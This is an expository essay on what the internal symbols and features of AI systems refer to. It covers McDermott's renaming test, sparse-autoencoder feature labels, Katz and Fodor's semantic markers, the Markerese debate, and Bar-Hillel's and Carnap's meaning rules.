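# What an AI System's Internal Concepts Refer To: Labels, Meaning and Reference

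## Labels, internal items and the things they name

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems contain internal items that people name with ordinary words. In a hand-written database of facts about animals, one such item is the symbol CANARY. In a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted by training, the items are patterns in the values it computes as it runs. A researcher may find a pattern that accompanies talk of canaries and label it "canary". Reference is the relation between a term, or an internal item, and the thing or kind in the world that it stands for. Philosophers have argued about reference in human language for well over a century. Questions about reference also arise for machines, because an internal item's label does not settle whether the item stands for canaries, something else or nothing.

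The question matters in practice for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes one major hope of the field as detecting unsafe processing that a system's outward behaviour does not show. An inspector who finds an item named "deception" inactive and concludes that the system is honest is assuming that the name correctly describes the item.

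### Label, vehicle, content, referent

Suppose a knowledge base, a store of facts in a formal notation that a program searches to answer questions, contains the line CANARY IS-A BIRD. (The canary has been a stock example since Allan Collins and Ross Quillian used it in their 1969 work on networks of word meanings.) Suppose also that a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, processes a sentence about a canary. At each layer, the model turns each piece of the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. On sentences about canaries, the point lies unusually far along one direction, which a researcher has labelled "canary".

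| | Knowledge base | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The English word that the symbol's letters spell | The English word in the researcher's catalogue |
| Vehicle | A token in memory, with links to other tokens | A direction in the network's activations |
| Content | Being a canary, if the token represents anything | Being a canary, or perhaps being a small yellow bird, or the word "canary" itself |
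| Referent | The kind canary, if the token has a referent | Whatever thing or kind the content picks out, if there is one |

The labels get their meaning from the people who use them. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) illustrates this with a dialogue about SkinVision, a program that analyses images of skin. Its designers could have let it output the graph of a function, but they had it print words instead, which saved doctors some training. A character called Philosopher argues that the printed words mean what they do because of the programmer's actions. If she had made the program print that a suspect is guilty of second-degree murder, she would have been the one saying so. The printed words therefore prove little, and the argument leaves open whether the state inside SkinVision that triggers them has a content of its own.

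In the philosophy of mind, a "vehicle" is the thing that represents and its "content" is what it represents. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2024) recommended these terms to interpretability researchers because they were using "feature" for both. For example, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that features "are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside a network. They also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are parts of dogs. Using "feature" only for the vehicle removes this ambiguity. It also separates the question of what a network represents (dogs, or only fluffy-looking things?) from the question of which part of the network represents it.

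Williams and colleagues define a vehicle as an item whose function is to encode content, so by their definition every vehicle has content. For questions about reference, it is safer to use "vehicle" in a weaker sense that means only the item, and to treat any content as something still to be shown.

Content also differs from referent. In 1892 the logician Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's referent from its sense, the meaning it has apart from that referent. Suppose the bakery in Mill Street is the oldest of a town's three bakeries. "The bakery in Mill Street" and "the oldest bakery in town" then refer to the same shop, but they differ in sense, because a newcomer could understand both phrases without knowing this. A general term such as "bakery in this town" has an extension, the set of all the things it applies to, in this case the three shops. If those are the only shops in town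 that sell coffee, "shop in this town that sells coffee" has the same extension but a different sense. "The bakery on the moon" has a sense but no referent. The word "canary" refers to a kind of bird, and its extension is the set of all canaries.

### McDermott's renaming test

In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott made fun of bad habits in his own field and admitted to sharing them. One was using what he called wishful mnemonics, names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL for parts of a program. Such names help in ordinary programming, where the programmer already knows how to do the job and readers can learn from the name what the code is for. But nobody in 1976 knew how to make a program understand, so a researcher who called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND was "merely begging the question", as McDermott put it in a passage that Mitchell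 (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*.

McDermott's remedy was to call the loop G0034 and see whether its author could still convince anybody that it implemented some part of understanding. He also allowed names that describe the mechanism, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER for a loop that finds intersections in a network of nodes. Its author would then have to argue that finding intersections amounts to understanding. Forty-five years later, Mitchell found the same habit in the names of tests. When programs outscored people on benchmarks with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their titles, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers read better than humans, although the benchmarks tested only very limited versions of those abilities.

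McDermott also applied the treatment to stored facts. Programmers of the time wrote lines such as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), meaning that happiness is a state of mind. McDermott suggested replacing STATE-OF-MIND with G1073, an arbitrary symbol of the kind the programming language Lisp can generate. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part Of You* replaces every name, including that of the relation, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073). A reader could not tell from this line what the program is about.

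A knowledge base of five lines is enough to see what such a replacement removes.

| As written | After renaming |
|---|---|
| CANARY IS-A BIRD | G1 R1 G2 |
| BIRD IS-A ANIMAL | G2 R1 G3 |
| PENGUIN IS-A BIRD | G4 R1 G2 |
| BIRD HAS WINGS | G2 R2 G5 |
| CANARY CAN SING | G1 R3 G6 |

Suppose the program has two rules. If *x* IS-A *y* and *y* IS-A *z*, it adds *x* IS-A *z*; if *x* IS-A *y* and *y* HAS *z*, it adds *x* HAS *z*. From the original lines it derives four more, namely that canaries and penguins are animals and that both have wings. If we rename the relations inside the rules as well, the program derives G1 R1 G3, G4 R1 G3, G1 R2 G5 and G4 R2 G5, which are the same four lines with the new names. Renaming preserves every inference and the whole pattern of which token stands in which relation to which.

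A reader can no longer tell that the subject is birds. All five lines are also true if G1 means taxis, G2 cars, G3 vehicles, G4 hearses, G5 wheels and R3 G6 "can carry fares". The pattern itself has little structure. Only the line about singing distinguishes G1 from G4, the tokens for canary and penguin, and without it, swapping the two throughout would change nothing.

The relation's name can mislead just as the nouns can. TWEETY IS-A CANARY and CANARY IS-A SPECIES are both good English, but if both are added, the program concludes that Tweety is a species. The phrase "is a" covers an individual's membership in a kind, a kind's inclusion in a wider kind, and other relations, while the program applies a single rule to all of them. McDermott devoted three pages to the abuse of "is a", as Jocelyn Ireson-Paine notes in a summary of the paper. Ronald Brachman's later paper *What is-a is and isn't*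 (1983) suggests splitting the relation into its semantic components and building knowledge bases from those. That would prevent the false conclusion about Tweety, but the components would still need names. The renaming test could be applied to them too, as it could to the semantic markers linguists have used to represent the parts of a word's sense.

The test doesn't show that the token lacks a referent. The program runs identically before and after the change, so if CANARY had a referent, G1 still has it. Renaming removes the English word, which was poor evidence of a referent, and the programmer then has to produce better evidence. In a robot, for example, the token might become active whenever the camera picks up a canary, and then make the robot fetch birdseed. Calling the token G1 would leave those connections in place, and an observer could use them to work out what the token has to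 do with canaries. Yudkowsky writes of deleted names that "they don't grow back", and that is true of the five lines above. He adds that someone who has watched a beaver chew a log can recognise the animal later whether or not anyone calls it a beaver, but the five lines contain no comparable information about canaries.

### How features get their labels

Nobody writes a neural network's internal items by hand, so researchers have to find them before they can name them. Neurons, the single numbers in a list of activations, are poor candidates because in language models one neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look at directions, each of which is a fixed way of combining many neurons. A feature is a direction that they treat as a unit of representation. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described the best-known feature as a specific combination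 of neurons that activates when the model encounters a mention or a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few ingredients. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give the standard account. Call the list of activations **x**. The autoencoder turns **x** into a new list **z**, which may be longer than **x** but has zeros in nearly every place. It then builds an approximation **x̂** by taking one stored direction for each place in **z**, multiplying it by the number in that place, and adding up the results along with a constant. Training adjusts the stored directions, and the encoder that produces **z**, so as to make this quantity small:

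L = ‖**x̂** − **x**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in **z**, multiplied by λ, a constant that the researcher sets. A larger λ pushes more of the numbers to zero. With λ = 0.1, a solution with two nonzero numbers, 3.1 and 0.8, and a squared error of 0.2 scores 0.2 + 0.39 = 0.59. Another with ten nonzero numbers whose sizes add up to 9 may cut the error to 0.05, but it scores 0.95, so training favours the sparser one. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the *K* largest numbers. Researchers want sparsity because they guess that a large body of text touches on a great many concepts, and any one sentence on only a few.

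Peng and colleagues use "feature" for the number in **z**; the vehicle is the direction which that number multiplies. Either way, the formula contains only activations and their reconstruction, so no term rewards a match with canaries, bridges or anything else outside the network. The features come out of training with serial numbers. The one that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call "Golden Gate Bridge" in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is 34M/31164353, which, like the names McDermott recommended, doesn't suggest a meaning.

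There are too many features for people to name by hand, so a second language model usually writes the labels. In the basic procedure that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers show the model texts on which a feature is strongly active and texts on which it is not, and ask what the first set has in common. They can then test the label by having a model mark new texts for that concept and measuring how well the marks match the feature's activity.

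One feature, labelled "Byzantine Empire", responds to English passages on Byzantine art and on clashes between the Blues and Greens in Constantinople, and also to French and Spanish passages about the Eastern empire and its emperor. No single word appears in all these texts, which suggests that the feature doesn't merely track a string of letters. Another feature from the same research, labelled "Something that ends in 'it'", does track only a string of letters. A feature labelled "canary" could respond to the subject of canaries or only to the letters in the word.

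A label of this kind is better supported than a wishful mnemonic, because someone has examined the feature's behaviour before naming it. But the evidence consists of texts. The English word in the label means what it does for the same reason that SkinVision's printed words do, and writing "canary" in the catalogue does not change the feature.

### Reference, inference and the correctness of labels

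Williams and colleagues ask what fixes the reference of such an item, for example what makes it represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. They suggest that philosophers might look for the answer in the item's relations to a network's inputs, its outputs, its training examples, or other such items. Items in the five-line knowledge base have only the last kind of relation. Items in a language model have all four, but the inputs and outputs of many such models are text, which leaves open whether relations to text about canaries can yield a relation to canaries.

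Which inferences the system draws with the item is a separate question. For the knowledge base, the four derived lines are the complete list. For the model, one would have to find out whether activity in the canary feature helps produce the answer that the animal has wings, for example by an intervention, in which one changes the feature's activity and observes the output. Good inferences do not guarantee reference, as the taxi example shows. A reliable connection with canaries does not guarantee any inferences either, since a device could ring a bell at every canary and do nothing else.

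Whether a human label is correct depends on the item's content, and so on what fixes that content. A direction labelled "canary" could stand for goldfinches and take part in sensible inferences about them. Scores for automatic labels avoid this problem by measuring something easier, how well the label agrees with the item's activity over a sample of texts. This compares only extensions, so it can't separate labels that differ in meaning but fit the same texts, as "canary" and "small yellow cage bird" might throughout the sample. A label that describes a feature's strongest activations also may not fit the rest. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

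## Breaking word senses into simpler parts

"Canary" and "small yellow cage bird" may fit all the same texts, but an English speaker knows they differ in meaning. One way to describe the difference is sense decomposition, which breaks a word's sense into simpler parts. In the standard example, the sense of "bachelor" divides into human, adult, male and unmarried. Decomposition also seems to make it easier to work out what a system's symbols refer to, because if most words divide into a small stock of simple parts, only those parts would need links to the world.

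### Dictionary entries and projection rules

Katz and Fodor (1963), in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory*, wanted to explain how people understand sentences they have never met. To separate meaning from grammar, they imagined people who receive an anonymous letter containing a single sentence. If it reads "The bill is large", an English speaker notices that the bill could be an invoice or a beak. Somebody who had a complete grammar of English but did not speak the language would not notice this, because the sentence has the same structure either way. The speaker also finds "The paint is silent" odd, and can tell which sentences paraphrase the one in the letter. Katz and Fodor looked for rules that would reproduce these judgements.

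Their theory consists of a dictionary and a set of projection rules that combine its entries. They took four senses of "bachelor" from ordinary dictionaries and rewrote each as a path through a tree.

| Sense of "bachelor" | Path |
|---|---|
| Man who has never married | noun → (Human) → (Male) → [who has never married] |
| Junior knight | noun → (Human) → (Male) → [young knight serving under another's standard] |
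| Graduate | noun → (Human) → [who has the lowest academic degree] |
| Seal | noun → (Animal) → (Male) → [young fur seal without a mate in the breeding season] |

The items in parentheses are semantic markers, formal symbols for parts of a sense that recur across the vocabulary. (Male), for example, also appears in the entries for "uncle" and "bull". The item in square brackets is a distinguisher, which records what is specific to that sense. Only markers affect how the projection rules combine senses, so the theory can record an ambiguity between two senses that differ only in their distinguishers, but cannot resolve it. Katz and Fodor noticed that nobody takes "The old bachelor finally died" to be about a young knight, so they moved youth out of the distinguisher and added a marker (Young) to the paths for the knight and seal senses.

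An entry can also carry a selection restriction, a condition on which words a sense can combine with. One sense of "honest" in the *Shorter Oxford English Dictionary* is "chaste", said of women. Katz and Fodor wrote it with the restriction ⟨(Human) & (Female)⟩, so the noun's path must contain both markers. Suppose the more common sense, "of good moral character", carries only ⟨(Human)⟩. The projection rule for an adjective and a noun then applies to "honest bachelor" as follows.

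1. It pairs each of the two senses of "honest" with each of the four senses of "bachelor", which gives eight pairs.
2. It discards every pair that violates a restriction. "Chaste" drops out everywhere, because no path for "bachelor" contains (Female). "Of good moral character" drops out for the seal. Three pairs remain.
3. For each remaining pair, it adds the adjective's markers below the noun's, leaves out any that the noun already has, and joins the distinguishers.

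For the "unmarried man" sense, the result is noun → (Human) → (Male) → (Evaluative) → (Moral) → [[of good moral character] [who has never married]]. A path like this for a whole phrase or sentence is called a reading.

Further rules combine the senses of words at each level of the grammatical tree, up to the whole sentence. In Katz and Fodor's example, "The man hits the colorful ball", two senses of "colorful" and three of "ball" (a dance, a round object, a cannonball) give six pairs, of which the rules allow four. "Hits" has two senses, colliding with something and striking it, and both require a physical object. This rules out the two pairs in which the ball is a dance. The other two pairs each combine with both senses of "hits", which gives the sentence four readings.

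### Ambiguity, anomaly, synonymy and inclusion

Several of the speaker's judgements can now be explained by counting and comparing readings. A sentence with two or more readings is ambiguous, and a sentence with none is anomalous. "Spinster insecticide" has no reading because the adjective "spinster" requires (Human), which the path for "insecticide" lacks. Two sentences are paraphrases if they share a reading, and full paraphrases if they share all their readings. Two words are synonymous if their entries are identical. "Unmarried bachelor" is redundant because the rule deletes everything that "unmarried" would add, and Katz and Fodor used this to explain why "Bachelors are unmarried" sounds empty.

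The entries for some pairs of words, such as "aunt" and "uncle", should differ only in that one has the marker (Female) and the other has (Male). Katz and Fodor listed "spinster" and "bachelor" as such a pair, but the path they printed for "spinster" also includes (Adult), which is missing from the one for "bachelor". A baby boy therefore fits their entry for "bachelor". The mistake is easy to correct, and readers can see it only because the entries are explicit.

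Inclusion of meaning, or hyponymy, depends on how the markers are arranged. Pitt, in *On Markerese*, explains a later version of Katz's notation with the word "rectangle". Its tree has (plane figure) at the top, then (rectilinear), (four-sided), (parallel-sided) and (right-angled), each below the last. Cutting the tree off after (four-sided) leaves the sense of "quadrilateral". One sense covers everything another covers when its tree is part of the other's tree and has the same top. Rectangles are therefore a kind of quadrilateral, and quadrilaterals a kind of plane figure. The marker (four-sided) by itself is also part of the tree, but it lacks the top, so it counts as a qualification rather than a wider kind. A plain list of properties joined by "and" would lose this distinction.

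Katz and Fodor deliberately left knowledge of the world out of their theory. Readers need facts about animals to know that alligator shoes are made from alligators and horse shoes are made for horses. Katz and Fodor described a party game in which one player names an obscure fact and the others invent a sentence that the fact disambiguates. Because almost any fact can serve in this game, they limited the theory to listing a sentence's possible readings. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that such dictionaries also leave out inferences that are part of meaning.

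Katz and Fodor also required the rules to operate on the shapes of symbols alone, so that people could apply them without using their own knowledge of English. This makes the theory's predictions testable, and it also means that McDermott's renaming test doesn't change those predictions. If we replace (Human) with G1 and (Male) with G2 in every entry and restriction, "honest bachelor" still has three readings and "spinster insecticide" still has none.

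### Primitives in the AI of the 1970s

AI researchers built programs on similar parts, which they usually called primitives. Roger Schank's conceptual dependency theory reduced action verbs to about a dozen primitive acts. One, ATRANS, stood for a transfer of possession. The theory gave "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary got a book from John" the same ATRANS structure, from which a program could infer that Mary now had the book.

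Yorick Wilks's preference semantics coded each word sense as a nested formula. Wilks's *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back* reprints his formula for "door", part of which combines primitives such as THRU, PART, NOTUSE and GOAL to express that a door's purpose is to keep people from passing through an opening. Wilks replaced Katz and Fodor's restrictions with preferences, which a sentence may break and still receive an interpretation. The preferred subject of "drink" is animate, so "My car drinks gasoline" breaks a preference. The program then looked up stored knowledge about cars, found that they consume gasoline, and replaced the structure for "drink" with the one for "consume". Wilks saw no firm boundary between a dictionary and knowledge of the world, which suited a program that had to handle ordinary text.

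### The Markerese objection

The philosopher Bruce Vermazen criticised Katz's theory in a 1967 review of two books. Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, credited him with similar criticisms and gave the objection its best-known form. Semantic markers are symbols, and Lewis treated them as the vocabulary of an artificial language he called Semantic Markerese. The rules that assign a reading to an English sentence translate it into that language. A person could learn to produce such translations without learning the conditions under which any English sentence would be true, and Lewis wrote that "semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics". Translation into Latin would serve about as well, since either translation helps only people who already understand the language it is in.

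Lewis proposed that a function determines what an expression applies to. Its input, which he called an index, combines everything other than meaning that can affect the output, including a possible world, a time, a place and a speaker. For a sentence, the output is true or false. For a common noun such as "canary", it is the set of things the noun applies to at that index. An adjective corresponds to a function that turns one noun's function into another. This works for "alleged Communist", which does not mean a Communist who also belongs to a set of alleged things.

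Lewis's functions can return real canaries, whereas Katz and Fodor's rules return only more symbols. But the functions don't explain why a word goes with one of them and not another. Lewis distinguished describing possible languages from describing the psychological and social facts that make one of them the language of a population, and *General Semantics* deals almost entirely with possible languages. The same gap would remain for a machine, because we can pair the symbol CANARY with the function that returns canaries or with the one that returns taxis, and neither function makes its pairing correct.

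### Katz's reply and the separation of sense from reference

Begley, in *Atomism and semantics in the philosophy of Jerrold Katz*, recounts how Katz answered in 1975. Katz held that a reading is a hypothesis about the structure of a sentence's meaning, just as a chemical diagram is a hypothesis about the structure of a molecule. Someone can know which diagram chemists assign to a bond without knowing what claim about the bond it expresses, and nobody concludes from this that chemists merely translate. He added that the relation between a reading and its sentence, unlike translation, runs in only one direction. If one sentence translates another, the second also translates the first, but an English sentence is not a reading of its own reading.

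The point about direction barely answers Lewis's complaint, which was about what a person learns from a reading. Katz granted that a person can know a sentence's reading without knowing its meaning. The chemical comparison is better, but it works because chemists can identify hydrogen without looking at diagrams. Katz's evidence for his markers was speakers' judgements about which expressions are synonymous, ambiguous or redundant. These judgements can show that "aunt" and "spinster" share a part, but not which things in the world that part applies to.

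Begley also reports a counterargument by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. A person can know that Lewis Carroll's line "All mimsy were the borogoves" is true if and only if all mimsy were the borogoves, without knowing what it means. This counts against any theory that only states truth conditions in words, but less against Lewis's, because his functions return things and truth values.

Pitt defends Katz by separating sense from reference altogether, and calls Lewis's demand for truth conditions "merely a statement of preference". He argues that formulas of logic also need an interpretation, and that logicians use them to make explicit the structure of what they represent. Markers do the same for senses, which Katz in his later work took to be abstract objects, independent of minds and languages. On this view, a sense determines only properties such as synonymy and redundancy, not what an expression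 refers to.

Katz (1982) argued in *Common Sense in Semantics* that a theory equating meaning with reference gets synonymy wrong, because "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" refer to the same animals but are not synonymous. Lewis's functions can distinguish these phrases, because in some possible world an animal has a heart and no kidneys. But Lewis admitted that his approach assigns the same function to all tautologies, and he said that something must be added to the functions to obtain full meanings.

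Katz's and Pitt's reply succeeds as a defence of decomposition, but it concedes that decomposition does not determine reference. If they are right, a complete and correct set of markers for "canary" would settle which expressions are synonymous with it, but not which birds, if any, it refers to. Followers of Frege would not accept this separation of sense from reference. They can reply that "sense determines reference" is an account of what senses are, a point made in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Katz's *Sense, Reference, and Philosophy*. On that account, markers that leave reference open do not yet specify a sense.

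### "Against Definitions" and Pitt's answer

Fodor himself turned against the theory. In 1980 he published "Against Definitions" with Merrill Garrett, Edward Walker and Cornelia Parkes, and many cognitive scientists took it to have refuted decomposition. Pitt's *In defense of definitions* (1999) sets out the 1980 paper's arguments and answers them.

One argument is that definitions cannot explain what every word refers to. "Bachelor" applies to whatever "unmarried man" applies to, and "man" applies to whatever its own definition applies to, but this chain must eventually reach words that have no definition. Empiricist philosophers had hoped these would be words for sensations and movements, but Fodor and his co-authors found no convincing example of an ordinary word defined in such terms.

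Pitt replies that they ran together two jobs, assigning a referent and constraining what the referent can be. Assignment connects language to the world. Constraint connects words to other words, and definitions do that even if nothing has yet been assigned to the simplest parts. If we treat the definition of "bachelor" as a plain conjunction and write ext for a term's extension, the constraint is:

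ext(bachelor) = ext(human) ∩ ext(adult) ∩ ext(male) ∩ ext(unmarried)

The equation implies that every bachelor is male, but it does not determine what any of the five terms applies to. Suppose that "human" applied to bicycles, "adult" to full-sized things, "male" to red things and "unmarried" to things for sale. "Bachelor" would then apply to full-sized red bicycles for sale, and the equation would still hold. Pitt's distinction therefore defends definitions against the objection by not requiring them to establish the initial connection between words and things in the world.

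He also points out that Fodor and his co-authors are no better off. If every word is primitive, as they proposed, there are far more primitives to connect to the world. They thought causal chains between words and things were the most promising way to connect them, and if some account of that sort works, a defender of decomposition can use it for the simplest parts. This argument is sound, but it means that decomposition saves work only if a separate theory of reference explains what the simplest parts refer to.

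Another argument concerns inferences such as the one from "The sky is blue" to "The sky is coloured". No further property can be added to being coloured to define "blue", so Fodor and his co-authors preferred to state such inferences one by one as meaning rules, without dividing the words' senses into parts. Pitt answers that a sense can have parts without having a definition, since the sense of "blue" may contain the sense of "coloured" plus a distinguisher that no other word expresses. He suggests that names of natural kinds may work the same way, against Hilary Putnam, who used the example of "lemon" to argue that such words have no analytic definition. Pitt also objects that separate rules leave facts unexplained. For example, someone who denies that "father" has parts must accept without explanation that "male father" is redundant.

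"Against Definitions" tested whether people's minds contain the structure that a definition describes. If "kill" means "cause to die", then "John killed Mary" has two clauses at the level of meaning, one in which John causes something and one in which Mary dies, while "John hit Mary" has only one. The paper used a method from a 1970 study by Willem Levelt, who had asked people to rate how closely two words in a sentence were related. In "John drove to the store and walked home", they rated "John" as equally related to "drove" and "walked", which suggested that ratings reflect more than word order. If "kill" contains a hidden clause boundary, people should therefore rate "John" and "Mary" as less closely related in "John killed Mary" than in "John hit Mary".

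The experimenters first had to show that ratings could detect differences in meaning that are not visible in the grammar. They used pairs such as "All of the men left" and "None of the men left", or "John ate an apple" and "John wanted an apple". Eating relates John to a particular apple, but wanting one need not. The ratings detected these differences. They showed no detectable difference between sentences with verbs like "kill" and sentences with verbs like "hit". The experimenters concluded that the definitions have no psychological reality.

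Pitt gives the negative result no weight, because the experimenters had checked their method only on differences that do not come from definitions. They could not check it on "kill", whose structure was in dispute, so they never showed that a definition would affect the ratings. He also doubts that Levelt's result involved hidden structure, since "John" may be the ordinary subject of both verbs.

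The criticism makes the experiment inconclusive, but it provides no evidence for definitions. The experimenters derived a prediction from a leading example of decomposition, and the prediction failed. Pitt proposed testing more directly whether the time people take to judge a phrase redundant varies with the complexity of the proposed analysis. He reported no results. Even a positive result would be evidence about how senses are structured in people's minds, not about what the parts refer to.

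### Wilks against Fodor and Lepore

If word meanings have no parts, a dictionary of meanings has very little to record. Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore accepted this when they attacked James Pustejovsky's *The Generative Lexicon* (1995), which had proposed richly structured entries. For them, the meaning of "dog" is DOG. Wilks replied that such an entry gives no information. A German learns something from reading that "dog" means *ein Hund*, but nothing from reading that it means DOG. If the capital letters are an arbitrary name for whatever the word denotes, G00971 would work equally well. Collins's basic English dictionary has 24 entries for "dog", and DOG doesn't show which of them is meant. A rule that capitalises every word could also replace the whole dictionary.

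These arguments show that the entry is useless to a reader. Like McDermott's renaming test, they do not settle whether the symbol has a referent. Fodor and Lepore would still have to explain what connects DOG to dogs.

Wilks and his opponents also disagreed about how a word affects the interpretation of the words around it. Pustejovsky, like many AI researchers, expanded "John wants a beer" to "John wants to drink a beer", using the rule that someone who wants a thing wants to do what people normally do with it. Fodor and Lepore would not let the meaning of "beer" affect the expansion of "want", and allowed only "wants to have". Wilks pointed out that their rule works for "I want a rest" only by accident, because "have a rest" is an idiom that has nothing to do with possession. He added that neither rule is a strict deduction, since a person can always want one thing without wanting another.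 The rule that draws on "beer" is more useful for a program that processes language because it improves the program's inferences, but it does not affect whether the program's symbol for beer refers to beer.

Wilks himself held that meaning is best thought of "as other words". A dictionary built this way must be circular, because it defines its words using only one another. Wilks accepted the circularity but denied that it is vicious. When a dictionary defines "furze" as "gorse" and "gorse" as "furze", the circle is too small to help anyone, but few dictionary circles are that small. On this view, no primitive needs its own link to an object. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, Wilks held that people compare whole structures of representation with the world, not single words.

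This answers the demand for a link from every primitive, but it does not explain reference. A large circle of definitions helps readers who already understand some of the words in it, but its size does not help a program that has only the circle, since every word can be renamed without changing how the definitions connect, whether there are two words or fifty thousand. Wilks's appeal to whole structures allows for some contact between a lexicon and the world, perhaps through the people who use it or through other parts of the system, but he did not explain how that contact would make the word "dog" refer to dogs.

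## Bar-Hillel's argument that dictionary entries do not supply inferences

A dictionary of semantic markers supports some inferences. If the path for "bachelor" contains (Male), a program given "Smith is a bachelor" can infer that Smith is male. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued that many other inferences are just as much a part of meaning, and that such a dictionary does not support them. He presented the argument in a talk, "The Outlook for Computational Semantics", at a conference in Las Vegas in December 1965. The talk is in Wayne State University's *Proceedings of the Conference on Computer-Related Semantic Analysis*. He returned to the subject in a 1967 paper, "Dictionaries and Meaning Rules".

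### The argument from "is warmer than"

Bar-Hillel was discussing how computers could make the meaning of ordinary sentences more explicit. This would help with translation and with checking statements for consistency, for example in medicine or law. Suppose someone writes in a hospital's maintenance log that at noon ward A was warmer than ward B, B warmer than C, and C warmer than A. These statements cannot all be true, but their grammar does not show this. Replacing "warmer than" with "next to" hardly changes the grammar but makes the three statements consistent.

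His argument runs as follows.

1. A semantic theory of English must account for the inferences that speakers can draw from the meanings of English words.
2. One of these leads from "A is warmer than B" and "B is warmer than C" to "A is warmer than C". Anyone who understands "is warmer than" has to accept it. It is a fact about English, not a law of logic.
3. Neither dictionary entries nor projection rules supply this inference. Dictionaries have an entry for "warm" but none for "is warmer than", and the entry for "warm" does not make the relation transitive. (A relation is transitive if it holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C.)
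4. A dictionary with projection rules is therefore not a complete semantic theory.

Bar-Hillel used Katz and Fodor's theory as his example because his audience knew it best, but he directed the argument at every existing theory. He wanted to keep dictionaries and add other kinds of meaning rules.

Many linguists in the room would have rejected the second step because they considered inference a matter for logic. Bar-Hillel answered that a logician can say what follows if a relation is transitive, but has no professional knowledge of whether the English phrase "is warmer than" expresses a transitive relation, so that information has to come from someone who studies English. The linguist Uriel Weinreich, who spoke next, gave two examples that support him. If John loves Mary and Mary loves Tom, it doesn't follow that John loves Tom. But if a glass contains water and the water contains a mineral,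 it does seem to follow that the glass contains the mineral. Both examples have the same grammatical pattern, so the difference must come from the verbs.

### Carnap's meaning postulates

Bar-Hillel took the idea of a meaning rule from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, with whom he had worked. Carnap's *Meaning Postulates* (1952) compares two sentences that people can recognise as true without checking any facts. "Fido is black or Fido is not black" is true because of "or" and "not", whatever "black" means. The truth of "If Jack is a bachelor, then he is not married" also depends on "bachelor" and "married", which the rules of logic do not cover. Carnap therefore added to a formal language the postulate that no bachelor is married.

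The first two formulas below are Carnap's, in modern notation. The other two follow the same pattern.

| Meaning rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| "Warmer" is transitive | ∀x∀y∀z (Warmer(x, y) ∧ Warmer(y, z) → Warmer(x, z)) |
| Nothing is warmer than itself | ∀x ¬Warmer(x, x) |
| Buying is the converse of selling | ∀x∀y∀z (Buys(x, y, z) ↔ Sells(z, y, x)) |
| Canaries are birds (hyponymy) | ∀x (Canary(x) → Bird(x)) |

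The symbol ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", and ↔ means "if and only if". Buys(x, y, z) stands for "x buys y from z", and Sells(z, y, x) stands for "z sells y to x".

In such a language, a sentence is analytic, or true by virtue of meaning, if the postulates logically imply it. For example, the two postulates for "Warmer" imply that if x is warmer than y, then y is not warmer than x. If each were warmer than the other, transitivity would make x warmer than itself, which the second postulate rules out. The same reasoning shows that the hospital log is inconsistent.

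Carnap also thought of postulates as excluding impossible cases. With two objects, a and b, there are four basic statements about warmth: a is warmer than a, a is warmer than b, b is warmer than a, and b is warmer than b. Each could be true or false, which gives sixteen combinations. The postulates permit three of them, in which a is warmer, b is warmer, or neither is.

Carnap adopted postulates because of a difficulty with relations. The theory of inductive logic he was developing required basic statements to be independent of one another, so that every combination of them was possible. He credited the mathematician John Kemeny and Bar-Hillel with separately discovering that "warmer" violates this requirement, and Kemeny with proposing the remedy. Properties such as being a bachelor cause less trouble, because the designer of a language can replace "bachelor" with independent predicates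 such as "male" and "married". Carnap pointed out that simple replacement does not work for relations. Sense decomposition is a replacement of this kind, so the 1951 discovery already gave Bar-Hillel a reason to doubt that dictionary entries could handle "is warmer than".

### Could a dictionary contain the rule?

Katz and Fodor's defenders have most to say about the third step. Ordinary dictionaries do have entries for the suffix "-er" and for "more". Suppose that, with their help, a theory analyses "x is warmer than y" as "the temperature of x is higher than the temperature of y". If t(x) is the temperature of x, the inference becomes:

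t(A) > t(B) and t(B) > t(C), therefore t(A) > t(C)

This follows only if we also have an axiom about "higher":

∀p∀q∀r (p > q ∧ q > r → p > r)

The axiom has the same form as the postulate for "Warmer". The analysis is still an improvement, because the same axiom also covers "taller", "older" and "heavier", which would otherwise each need their own postulate.

The analysis also excludes some cases that Carnap's two postulates permit. With three objects there are nine basic statements, which give 512 combinations of true and false, and the postulates permit nineteen of these. In six of the nineteen, one object is warmer than another while the third is neither warmer nor colder than either. If temperatures are numbers on a scale, the analysis rules out all six, because the third object would be as warm as each of the other two, which would make those two equally warm.

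A defender could say that the axiom about "higher" belongs to mathematics, so linguists need not supply it. The inference would then depend on mathematics and the meaning of "warmer", and the second step would need rewording. Either way, the markers and projection rules do not supply the axiom.

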